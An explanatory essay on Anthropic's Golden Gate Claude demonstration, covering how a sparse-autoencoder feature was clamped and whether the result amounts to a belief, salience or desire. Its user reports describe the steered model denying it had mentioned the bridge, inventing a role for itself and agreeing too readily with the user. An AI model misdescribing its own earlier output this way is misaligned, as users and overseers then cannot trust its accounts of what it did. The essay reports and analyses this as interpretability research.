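# Golden Gate Claude: whether clamping a concept feature creates a belief, salience or a desire

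## How Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Golden Gate Claude was a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic made it available to the public online for 24 hours in May 2024 as a research demonstration. It mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers, whatever the question, and occasionally described itself as the bridge. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern associated with the bridge among the numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and they held that pattern at a high fixed value throughout the demonstration. They did not retrain the model or add any instruction about bridges to its input.

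People often describe Golden Gate Claude in mental terms, saying that it was obsessed, that it thought it was a bridge, or that it couldn't help itself. Whether any of these descriptions fits is partly a philosophical question, but they all concern the effect of one change to the model, so it helps to know exactly what that change was.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a rescaled copy of the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the original. Researchers call this vector, which accumulates every layer's contribution, the residual stream. After the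 final layer, the model turns the vector at the last token into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

The value of this vector at a given layer is the model's activation there. Anthropic's method is based on two hypotheses about activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions, called features, so that text about the Golden Gate Bridge gives the activation a larger component along one particular direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a model has far more features than its vectors have entries. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

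If both hypotheses hold, no single entry of the vector stands for the bridge, and someone has to recover the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of a very long list:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction of it, b a constant vector and dᵢ the direction of feature i. The coefficient fᵢ(x) measures how active feature i is. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes it as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, with any negative result set to zero:

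fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + aᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to jointly minimize the squared distance between x and x̂ and the total activity of the features. The penalty on activity makes the autoencoder sparse by pushing most coefficients to zero on any given token. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but label each feature after training by looking at the texts on which it is active.

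Anthropic trained three of these autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. The largest had about 34 million features. About 65% of them were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left some 12 million in use. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so it may miss as much as a third of what passes through the middle layer. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

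### What the bridge feature responds to

The feature is labelled 34M/31164353 because it is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers fed in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in every version. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. This is decent evidence that the feature tracks the bridge itself and not an English phrase.

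Some of the feature's weak activations fall on other San Francisco landmarks or on similar bridges and monuments elsewhere, and many fall on text with no visible connection to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations from 0 (the feature has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, but they are rare, and critics pointed out that the median activation, by the same grading, is irrelevant to the bridge. On this view, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature when it is strongly active and leaves open what it does most of the time.

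Templeton and colleagues anticipated some of this. They list several possible causes: the size of an activation may represent the model's confidence, the feature may be weakly active for related ideas, the autoencoder may separate concepts imperfectly, features that are not quite at right angles may interfere with each other, or the label may be slightly wrong. They also doubt that very weak activations mean much, because setting small ones to zero can make features more specific while barely worsening the reconstruction. The largest activations also have the most influence on what the model does.

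The reply is good enough for the demonstration, where the feature never had a low value. But it leaves open what the feature represents at very high values. Anthropic clamped the feature well above the highest value in its data, so no natural text shows what it represents at that level.

A label also describes only when a feature is active, which may not match how the feature affects the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model, gives examples of this mismatch. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views shifted the model's answers on immigration by 21.6%, while turning up an immigration feature shifted them by 3.9%. So we have to test what turning on 34M/31164353 does to the model, because we can't infer it from the feature being active when the bridge comes up.

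### Replacing one coefficient

Steering is the general name for changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Clamping is the kind of steering that holds one feature at a fixed value. Because the autoencoder's reconstruction is lossy, Anthropic could not simply swap it in for the real activation without throwing away everything the sum had missed. The procedure therefore begins by setting the missing part aside:

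e = x − x̂

This is the reconstruction error, and x is exactly x̂ + e. Now let g be the bridge feature. In the sum for x̂, the researchers replace the coefficient f_g(x) with a number c of their own choosing and leave every other coefficient alone. Then they add the error back:

x′ = (x̂ with c in place of f_g(x)) + e

The later layers receive x′ in place of the activation that the earlier layers produced. Anthropic makes this replacement at every token, in both the user's message and the model's reply.

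Most of this cancels. The vectors x and x′ share the constant b, the error e and every term of the sum except one. Subtracting leaves only the difference in that term:

x′ = x + (c − f_g(x))·d_g

Clamping a feature therefore adds its direction to the residual stream, multiplied by the clamped value minus the natural value. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, gives much the same formula. The autoencoder supplies the direction and measures the natural value, and the other 34 million features don't affect the calculation.

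An example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Suppose activations have three entries, b is zero, and there are two features, a bridge feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a money feature with direction (0, 0, 1). If the highest bridge activation in the data is 2 and we clamp the bridge feature to ten times that, then c = 20. The table shows two tokens, one from a question about spending ten dollars and one from a sentence about the toll on the bridge.

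| Illustrative values | Token in "spend $10" | Token in "the bridge toll" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation x | (0.5, 0.2, 3.1) | (1.4, 1.4, 1.1) |
| Money coefficient | 3 | 1 |
| Bridge coefficient | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (0, 0, 3) | (0.9, 1.2, 1) |
| Error e | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Reconstruction with bridge at 20 | (12, 16, 3) | (12, 16, 1) |
| New activation x′ | (12.5, 16.2, 3.1) | (12.5, 16.2, 1.1) |
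| What the clamp added | 20 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 18.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The clamp does not change the third entry, which carries the information about money, so the later layers can still detect that the user's question is about ten dollars.

The bridge coefficient, however, no longer gives the later layers any information about the text. It is 20 on both tokens, and no change to the prompt can lower it, because the clamp makes up any difference. The feature's natural value lies between zero and its maximum, so clamping it at ten times the maximum always adds between nine and ten times the maximum. In practice, the clamp was close to adding the same vector at every token.

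### How hard to push

Templeton and colleagues measured steering strength in multiples of a feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data. In their published example, they clamped the bridge feature to 10 times that maximum, and the model called itself the bridge. They used 5 times the maximum for a feature about transit infrastructure and 3 times for one about errors in code. Most of their experiments used multiples between −10 and 10. Anthropic gave no figure for the public demonstration, so it may have used a different setting from the one in the paper.

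Oddly, clamping needs values several times the feature's maximum, even though a text about the Golden Gate Bridge gets the model to talk about the bridge with the feature at or below that maximum. The researchers suspect this is because clamping changes only one feature. A mention of the bridge in natural text would activate a cluster of related features, so a single feature has to compensate for the absence of the rest. This is only a guess, but their maps of the features lend it some support. The bridge feature has close neighbours for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to eleven finer ones in the largest.

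A second possible reason is that the model's later layers largely undo a small push. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took activations from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, moved them along circles through the activation space, and measured where the later layers spread nearby points apart or squeezed them together. Activations from real text sat in separate basins, regions toward which the layers pull nearby points, with barriers between them. On this picture, steering works once the push carries the activation over a barrier. Nobody has run the test on Claude 3 Sonnet. If the same holds there, clamping should produce little of interest at ordinary values and a marked change at larger ones, as Templeton and colleagues saw.

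Clamping the feature at around 100 times its maximum typically makes the model produce nonsense, such as the same token over and over. Each layer rescales the residual stream, which explains much of this. In the example above, when the "spend $10" activation is scaled to length 1, its money entry is 0.99 before the clamp, 0.15 with the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, and 0.015 at 100 times. The activation still represents the question, but that part is now tiny compared with the bridge part.

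In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove more generally that as the strength of a steering vector grows without limit, the model's next-token probabilities approach values that depend only on the vector, not on the prompt. The same few tokens are then the most likely whatever came before, so the model repeats itself. When they steered models very hard toward joy, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". They derived their vectors from contrasting sets of prompts rather than from an autoencoder, but the proof of the limit doesn't depend on where the vector came from, so it should also apply to a clamp.

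Clamping a feature is useful only within a range of strengths, between those that have no effect and those that make the model collapse. For 29 features related to social bias and politics, Anthropic put this range between −5 and 5. Outside it, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell sharply. The bridge feature was not among the 29, and its best range may well be different. Still, if both studies use the same units, the published bridge example clamped the feature at a strength that impaired the model when applied to other features. Some of Golden Gate Claude's odder behaviour could therefore be malfunction rather than evidence of a state of mind.

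### Why it was not a prompt or a new model

An operator could make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer much more easily than by clamping a feature, by instructing it to do so in a system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. Anthropic was careful to distinguish its demonstration from this method and from fine-tuning, in which further training on examples changes the model's weights.

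A system prompt is part of the text, so the model processes it from the first layer and can quote it if someone asks why the bridge keeps coming up. A clamp changes activations partway through the network without adding any text. It affects the layers before that point only through the model's own earlier output, which they process as input and which may already mention the bridge many times. To detect that it has been altered, the model would have to rely on that output or on the altered activations themselves.

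Like clamping, fine-tuning adds no instruction to the text, but it spreads its effect over a great many weights, and it is hard to tell afterwards what has changed. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature left the weights unchanged, so removing the clamp restores the original Claude 3 Sonnet in the next conversation.

Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning both steered small open models far more effectively than autoencoder features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, closed most of the gap to one form of fine-tuning by choosing features more carefully, but prompting still worked better. Clamping does allow a cleaner experiment, because any difference between what Golden Gate Claude said and what Claude 3 Sonnet would have said comes from one vector added at one layer.

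The arithmetic does not determine what role that vector played in the later layers, and there are three readings. The first is that the clamp gave the model a false belief, either that it was the bridge or that the conversation was about the bridge. The second is that it made the bridge extremely salient, so that the bridge influenced the next word more than other topics did, without the model taking anything to be true or worth bringing about. The third is that it gave the model a desire for its answers to be about the bridge, and the model steered them there for that reason.

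## What the clamped model said

Accounts of Golden Gate Claude often merge a single exchange in the research paper, in which the model said it was the bridge, with conversations from the public demonstration two days later. The steering strength may have differed between the two, and in one long conversation from the demonstration the model never claimed to be a bridge.

### One exchange at 10 times the maximum

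In a paper published on 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum and asked Claude 3 Sonnet about its physical form. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* quotes the model's normal and clamped answers. Normally, the model said that it had no physical form and existed as software. Under the clamp, it said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its physical form as the bridge itself, with its orange colour, towers and suspension cables.

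These two answers are the closest thing on the public record to a controlled test of the bridge feature, because the question stayed the same and only the clamp changed. But with only one answer from each version of the model, we can't tell how often the clamped model would have said something else. The wording of the question may also have mattered, since asking what someone's physical form is presupposes that they have one. The ordinary model rejected that presupposition, while the clamped model accepted it and named the bridge.

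### Twenty-four hours in public

Anthropic opened the demonstration on 23 May 2024 and announced it in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). Visitors to the company's chat site could reach the model by clicking a bridge logo. The programmer Simon Willison shared some of its answers the next day in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). He later added that the model seemed to have gone about 24 hours after its release. This matches Anthropic's figure, so the demonstration ran from 23 to 24 May. A user of the model wrote in the UCSF NeuroAI Lab's blog post *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* that it was up for "a few days", which is probably a mistake.

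Anthropic gave three examples of what to expect. If a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say it imagined looking like the bridge.

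The first two answers still do what the user asked. Paying a toll is a way to spend $10, and the story has a lover and a beloved. The third is a weaker claim than the answer in the paper, since someone can imagine looking like a bridge without thinking they are one.

Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it said would suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The model attributed the bridge's properties to a pelican, much as the model in the paper attributed them to itself, so any explanation of "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" should also account for the pelican answer.

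He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply is laid out as a recipe, with quantities and numbered steps, but contains no pretzels. The ingredients include a box of baked Golden Gate Bridge bricks ("or other bricks if unavailable") and a gallon of seawater, alongside ordinary amounts of flour, sugar and chocolate. The cook lets the fog roll in, crosses above the bridge by balloon or helicopter, pours chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and leaves it to dry so pedestrians can still walk along it. One step contains the non-word "divtain".

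Some of the clamped model's behavior looks like damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, collected reactions to the demonstration in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024). One user, Jskf, thought the clamp broke the model too much, because it misread questions as well as drifting to the topic, and wanted a slider for the clamped value. A participant in *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, a chat thread from the time, had the same trouble after offering to pass a message on to someone. The model's first reply left out the bridge but missed the point of the offer. On the second attempt, it misunderstood in the same way and then quickly changed the subject to the Golden Gate. On the third, it stayed with the conversation a little longer, acknowledged that it was about a man named Josh, and then went on about the bridge.

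### A game of not mentioning the bridge

Issa Rice posted a conversation with the model on 24 May, under the username riceissa and the title *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024). The post has fifteen replies from the model and fourteen messages from Rice, but leaves out whatever prompted the first reply. In that reply, the model welcomed Rice to the Golden Gate Bridge and described a clear spring day there, with people running, biking and taking photos.

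Rice asked the model who it was. It said its name was Claude, that Anthropic had created it and that it had no physical form. It also said it was "particularly fascinated" by the Golden Gate Bridge. When Rice asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, it denied being obsessed or fixated and said its role was to provide information about notable landmarks. This explanation fits its behaviour quite well, but the model made it up, since nobody had given it that role.

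Rice then asked why the model kept mentioning the bridge. It answered "You're absolutely right", but then denied having mentioned the bridge at all in its first response, claiming it had "only described views of the iconic bridge". It said it had later pretended, on a whim, to be in San Francisco, and it offered to stop bringing the bridge up.

Rice proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for the next ten responses. The model agreed not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge" and suggested playing with other landmarks. When Rice declined, the model restated the rule and mentioned the bridge again. These two lapses are weak evidence, because it is awkward to accept a rule about the bridge without mentioning it.

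The model did best in its next reply, when Rice asked how it was doing and it talked about morning fog, clearing skies and the marine winds of "the bay area" without naming the city or the bridge. When Rice asked again who it was, the model repeated that it was Claude, an AI without a physical form, but added that it could digitally recreate San Francisco's landmarks. It said it would try to say this "without mentioning the massive bridge this time". Rice told it that it had lost. The model admitted that it "couldn't resist", and said in a single sentence that it would stop trying to avoid the subject and be more obedient.

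They played again, and Rice asked where it was located. The model said it couldn't mention its location because that would mean discussing the bridge. It then offered the bright orange colour and the churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. Rice asked why it had mentioned San Francisco, and it denied having done so in that round. Rice ruled that even denials counted. The model conceded, said that avoiding the bridge was harder than it had expected, and promised to do better.

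Rice asked the model once more where it was. It answered that it was on the Pacific coast, amid salty mist and cargo ships, with the Golden Gate Bridge to the west. When Rice pointed out the slip, the model wrote that it was laughing heartily. It said that since it couldn't avoid the bridge, it should "embrace it", and that it would never get tired of admiring "her beauty".

Fourteen of the model's fifteen replies mentioned San Francisco or the bridge. That figure exaggerates the effect of the clamp, because Rice kept raising the subject, and any model would mention the bridge when asked why it was obsessed with it. Six of Rice's messages mentioned neither the city nor the bridge, and the model still brought up at least one of them in five of its six replies to those messages.

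The model never said that it was the bridge. Both times Rice asked who it was, it gave its name as Claude. When Rice asked where it was, it described the bridge as something it could see, which would put it near the bridge. That answer is inconsistent with having no physical form, but it also differs from the claim in the paper. Rice never asked about its physical form, and Anthropic may have used a lower clamping strength for the public than for the paper, so the difference could come from the question, the strength or chance.

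### Changing the subject, and giving in

Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article about later research at Anthropic, describes another user who asked the model for an apple pie recipe without the bridge. The model gave a few steps, then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It then wrote "Whoops, let me start over" and said that it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the bridge. It added that the two "don't actually go together", which is true but gives little support to that claim.

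Here the model noticed the slip without help, whereas Rice had to point out each one. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wondered whether a model that can recognize its own odd output could also detect the odd internal state that caused it. That question partly led to his later experiments on introspection. According to Transformer, though, the model mostly seemed unaware that it was behaving strangely.

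In *Links for May 2024* (2024), Scott Alexander shared more cases of apparent awareness from a user called ElytraMithra. He found some of them "kind of scary" because the model seemed to have flashes of insight in which it was "realizing" (his quotation marks) that something was wrong. He thought another reply showed the model accepting its fate.

The latest and most detailed first-hand description comes from a 2026 comment on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post on the limits of steering. The commenter recalled that Golden Gate Claude would often try to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded, though it was fighting an effect that was hard to overcome. The commenter also remembered that users could get it into states where it was thrilled to be thinking about the bridge and wanted nothing more than to swoon over it. This is a memory from two years earlier with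 no transcript attached, but it fits Rice's conversation, in which the model begins with denials and promises and ends by embracing the topic.

When Templeton and colleagues turned up a feature for slurs, the model switched between using slurs and saying how horrible it was to use them. It had alternated between a behaviour and an objection in the same way with the bridge feature. Mowshowitz thought this made sense because Anthropic's training would still be pushing against the clamp.

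### Five kinds of behaviour

These outputs fall into five kinds, and a theory that explains one of them may not explain another.

| Kind | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion | Bridge bricks in a pretzel recipe | Anthropic's examples and nearly every user's report |
| Self-identification | "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" | The exchange in the paper, and a milder form in Anthropic's announcement |
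| Denial | Claiming not to have mentioned the bridge | Rice's conversation |
| Failed restraint | Agreeing to leave the bridge out, then putting it in | Rice's conversation and the apple pie recipe |
| Enthusiasm | Never getting tired of admiring the bridge | Rice's conversation and the 2026 recollection |

Intrusion has by far the best support, because several people independently saw it on requests unrelated to bridges. Two users saw failed restraint, on quite different tasks. The clearest case of self-identification, which made the model famous, comes from Anthropic's laboratory rather than the public demonstration.

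The model's denials and enthusiasm are harder to attribute to the clamp. Its denials to Rice came after pointed questions, and one began by saying that Rice was right. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, describes sycophancy, the tendency of models to give answers that match what the user believes or wants instead of true ones. An unclamped Claude 3 Sonnet might also have agreed with Rice too quickly and then misdescribed its own earlier replies. Much of what people write about the Golden Gate Bridge is admiring, and a model that has learned from such writing will tend to sound enthusiastic when it talks about the bridge.

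### Missing logs and controls

We would need to give the model the same prompts many times, with and without the clamp, to tell which behaviours the clamp caused. Apart from the exchange about physical form, nobody has published such a comparison for the bridge feature. There is no complete log of the demonstration, so we can't say what fraction of replies mentioned the bridge or how often the model said it was the bridge.

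The public record consists of what users chose to post, and they had reason to post the funniest or most unsettling replies. Rice's file is less selective than most because it includes the dull turns, but it is still one conversation, by a user who was deliberately testing the model. Transformer quotes only a few sentences of the apple pie exchange. The UCSF blogger selected the model's replies from their own chats and from social media.

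The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a related complaint about the paper, accusing Anthropic of showing off cherry-picked examples. Mowshowitz reports that one of the researchers assured him they weren't cherry-picked. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic published 3,000 features chosen at random. That is a decent answer to the charge that the researchers selected unusually tidy features, but it doesn't address which conversations users selected.

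Sampling adds more noise. The user who tried the same conversation three times was surprised by how much the replies differed, and one reply didn't mention the bridge. Most people who posted a reply showed only one attempt. Some may have been talking to the wrong model, since one user in the same chat thread used ordinary Claude for a while before noticing the bridge icon.

### What the demonstration established

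Despite these gaps, the demonstration was good evidence that the bridge feature influences what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge. Anthropic argued the same for its features in general, because changing them changed the model's behaviour in corresponding ways. The argument is persuasive for the bridge feature because the clamped model wrote about tolls, fog, orange paint, suspension cables and pedestrians in recipes and stories where they didn't belong. In the later layers, the feature's direction was evidently linked to this bridge in particular and to much of what the model had learned about it.

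Anthropic went further and concluded that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The demonstration gives this claim less support. It shows that setting the feature to a very high value is enough to bring the bridge into the model's answers, but not how much the feature contributes at the values it takes in ordinary text, or whether the model could talk about the bridge without it.

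The method was not new. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never come across steering and were new to the idea of making a model obsessed with something. He said this was probably the largest model he had seen anyone steer, but that the advance was one of degree.

### How observers described it

Templeton and colleagues wrote that the model had started to "self-identify" as the bridge, which describes what it said and is fairly neutral about why it said it. Anthropic's post used more psychological language, describing an "identity crisis" and a model "effectively obsessed" with the bridge. VentureBeat described the model as "thinking it was" the bridge. All three descriptions appeared before the public could use the model, so anyone who had followed the news had already read a psychological account of its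 behavior before trying the demonstration.

Many users liked the model as a character. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, said he loved it and the industry could stop making language models now. The pseudonymous commentator Roon wanted future AI systems to have similar "strange obsessions". Jonathan Mannhart, another user, found it motivating to hear a model talk excitedly about a topic that fascinated it, and thought students could learn a lot from a model fixated on a topic they had chosen. Others felt sorry for it. Mowshowitz noted that some people found it disturbing to tie Claude up in knots, and another commenter under *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* remembered feeling "a bit bad" for it.

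The UCSF NeuroAI Lab blogger presented the collected replies to Claude 3 Opus as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient. Opus listed confabulation (producing false memories without meaning to deceive), perseveration (returning to a topic after the conversation has moved on) and a lack of insight, since the patient "believes they have a physical form" as the bridge. It also suggested two possible kinds of dementia. The symptoms describe the text reasonably well. Perseveration matches the intrusions rather well, and confabulation matches the denials. But the blogger had told Opus that the speaker was a patient with dementia. Patients have beliefs, so a patient's false statement looks like a false belief. We therefore can't use the diagnosis to determine whether Golden Gate Claude had any false beliefs.

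These people mostly knew how Anthropic had produced the behaviour, because the announcement explained it and a notice under every reply warned them not to expect "reasonable" responses. They still described it in mental terms, some more cautiously than others. The UCSF blogger put "believing" in quotation marks, as Alexander did with "realizing". Mowshowitz used none when he wrote that the model "thinks it is the physical bridge, and also it gets obsessed". He describes a belief and an obsession, and a model could have either without the other. Rice's model brought up the bridge or its city in almost every reply, but said it was Claude when Rice asked who it was.

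## What separates a concept from a belief, a salient topic and a desire

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers builds on the difference between concepts and propositions. A concept, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, stands for a thing or a kind of thing. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large" or "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". A propositional attitude is a stance toward a proposition. Someone can believe that the bridge is large, want it to be large, or suppose that it is for the sake of argument.

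Chalmers argues that a list of a model's active concepts would leave out most of what we want to know. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal. He also separates standing attitudes, which a neural network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which exist in its activations while it runs. Clamping didn't change the weights, so any belief or desire it produced was occurrent.

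### Why the feature counts as a concept

Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the bridge feature works like a human concept. A concept lets someone recognize the same thing under many descriptions and tell it apart from similar things, and the feature's strong activations fit both requirements.

They accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the feature represents the bridge, since any system that learns to predict text will develop internal variables that merely correlate with what the text is about. They therefore also require the feature to influence the model's behaviour about the bridge in a way that explains why the model gets things right. Their evidence is the clamp, but the clamped model was getting things wrong, so the clamp does little to show that the feature explains the model's success.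 A better test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model got worse at answering questions about the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss the answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", which they attribute to the public demonstration, although it comes from the research paper. Many philosophers hold that a concept must have correct and incorrect uses. On one view, this requires only that other people can judge the use. On another, an internal state can be in error once a history of selection has given it the function of representing something. Training is a kind of selection, so the bridge feature could have the function of representing the bridge. On either view, the model misapplied the concept when it described its own physical form as the bridge.

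Misapplying a concept doesn't require a false belief, though. A child who calls a teacher "Mum" isn't confused about who their mother is. Golden Gate Claude's error was also unusual because Anthropic had set the feature by hand, like someone holding a fuel gauge's needle at "full". The reading is wrong, but its effects depend on what else is connected to the gauge.

In Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, having a concept is the most basic kind of understanding. Grasping a fact requires a connection between features, such as the one between *Michael Jordan* and *basketball player*. To believe it was the bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet would need a similar connection between its bridge feature and whatever it used to represent itself.

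### From a concept to an attitude

These distinctions suggest a short argument that the clamp could not, on its own, have given the model a belief or a desire:

1. The bridge feature encodes a concept.
2. The clamp changes only how active that feature is.
3. A concept can occur in any number of propositions, and making it more active doesn't select one of them.
4. A proposition can be the object of many different attitudes, and representing it doesn't select one of them.
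5. So amplifying the feature does not by itself give the model any particular attitude.

Chalmers would not accept that every feature encodes a concept. The feature Anthropic found for unsafe code might encode the proposition that a piece of code is unsafe. Another feature might encode the model's own uncertainty, which is an attitude. A feature that is active when the model flatters the user seems to encode something more like a character trait.

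Chalmers treats the bridge feature as a concept, and Beckmann and Queloz's evidence supports him. But the feature is always active at a particular token, and in ordinary text this means that the bridge has come up there. It may be more like a symbol on a map, where printing a bridge at some spot amounts to claiming that a bridge is there. Chalmers is willing to count map-like representations as propositional in a broad sense. If the feature works this way, clamping it could encode the proposition "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge", which is false when the user has asked about spending $10. The first premise is therefore less secure for that proposition than for "I am the bridge".

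The second premise is true only at the middle layer. If the clamp led to a belief or a desire, it did so through its effects on the later layers and on the conversation, which filled up with the model's own remarks about bridges.

Whether a more active concept can select a proposition depends on how models join concepts together. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on a model that reads sentences such as "Greg lives in Italy". The vectors for *Greg* and *Italy* share values in one part of the activation space, which marks them as belonging together. A clamp adds nearly the same vector at every token, so it does not obviously link the bridge to one thing rather than another. A prompt can link them. The question "What is your physical form?" supplies a subject and a relation, and a clamped concept is likely to fill the remaining gap.

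The fourth premise is true in general, but a particular model may always use a given representation in the same way. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, is a good example. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) recounts how researchers trained simple classifiers to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. They then edited the activations so that a black piece became a white one, and the model's next moves suited the edited board. Chalmers thinks this makes a strong case that the model had a belief-like attitude toward a proposition about that square.

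The Othello researchers also steered their model, so we can't rule out a change of belief just because Anthropic only steered Claude 3 Sonnet. The argument's conclusion still holds, but only for a clamp by itself. A clamp, a prompt and the later layers could together produce an attitude, and we have to look at what the resulting state does to tell which attitude it is.

### Direction of fit

In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of how belief differs from desire. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record could contain exactly the same words, but if the man's purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in his shopping, and if they don't match the record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it is supposed to match the world, while a desire is like the list because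 the world is supposed to match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

Michael Smith later restated the idea in terms of causes: when someone has a perception that conflicts with p, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire for p tends to persist and dispose them to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001) reply in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that this gets many cases wrong. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry. Fred watches black storm clouds approach and is still sure it won't rain. Sue wants the 49ers to win, but her desire fades whenever they start losing. If Smith answered that a belief disappears only when the person accepts the contrary evidence, his definition would be circular, because accepting evidence is already a kind of belief.

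This is a good objection to defining belief and desire by direction of fit. It is a weaker objection to using direction of fit as evidence of whether a state is a belief or a desire, because most beliefs usually change when evidence contradicts them.

Because of the clamp, no prompt could lower the bridge feature, so we can't tell from its persistence whether it worked as a belief or as a desire. The Alignment Forum post *direction of fit* describes a robot with a stored expectation about how a handshake will go. A single parameter sets how much the robot revises this expectation during the handshake. The expectation works like a belief when the parameter is high and the robot goes along with the other person, and like a desire when the parameter is low and the robot grips firmly without revising anything.

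Like the robot's expectation, a clamped feature can't be revised, but that isn't enough to make it a desire. The robot also has an arm that pushes the handshake toward what it expects, and without something like the arm, a fixed representation could just as well be a very stubborn belief. It is therefore more useful to apply the test to what the model builds on the feature, for example by checking whether it drops the claim to be the bridge when given a good reason.

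### What each state does

Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four causal relations that functionalists often treat as typical of belief. People tend to believe what follows from their other beliefs and what they perceive in good conditions. If they believe an action will get them something they want, they tend to form an intention to do it. When sincere, they tend to say what they believe. Golden Gate Claude's statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" bears directly only on the last relation, and people can easily say things they don't believe.

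In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when it had to complete a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called". Even an edit aimed at one specific proposition produced something patchier than an ordinary belief, which would normally show up in both responses.

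The simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that a creature desires p if it is disposed to act in ways that bring p about. This awkwardly implies that a woman who stutters desires to stutter. The usual fix is to say that a creature desires p if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about. A desire then affects which means someone chooses, so a person who wants a mango will try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where they believe they can get one.

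Dennis Stampe found a case that the repair doesn't handle. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and this belief makes him serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Similarly, a model that mentions the bridge because someone has just told it not to could be doing so without a desire to mention it.

Desires also have conditions of satisfaction. "Nora wants tea" doesn't specify whether she wants to own a cup or drink one, or whether she wants it soon or just someday, though there is a fact about each. "It wanted the bridge" is incomplete in the same way. The claim at issue here is that the model wanted its answers to be about the bridge.

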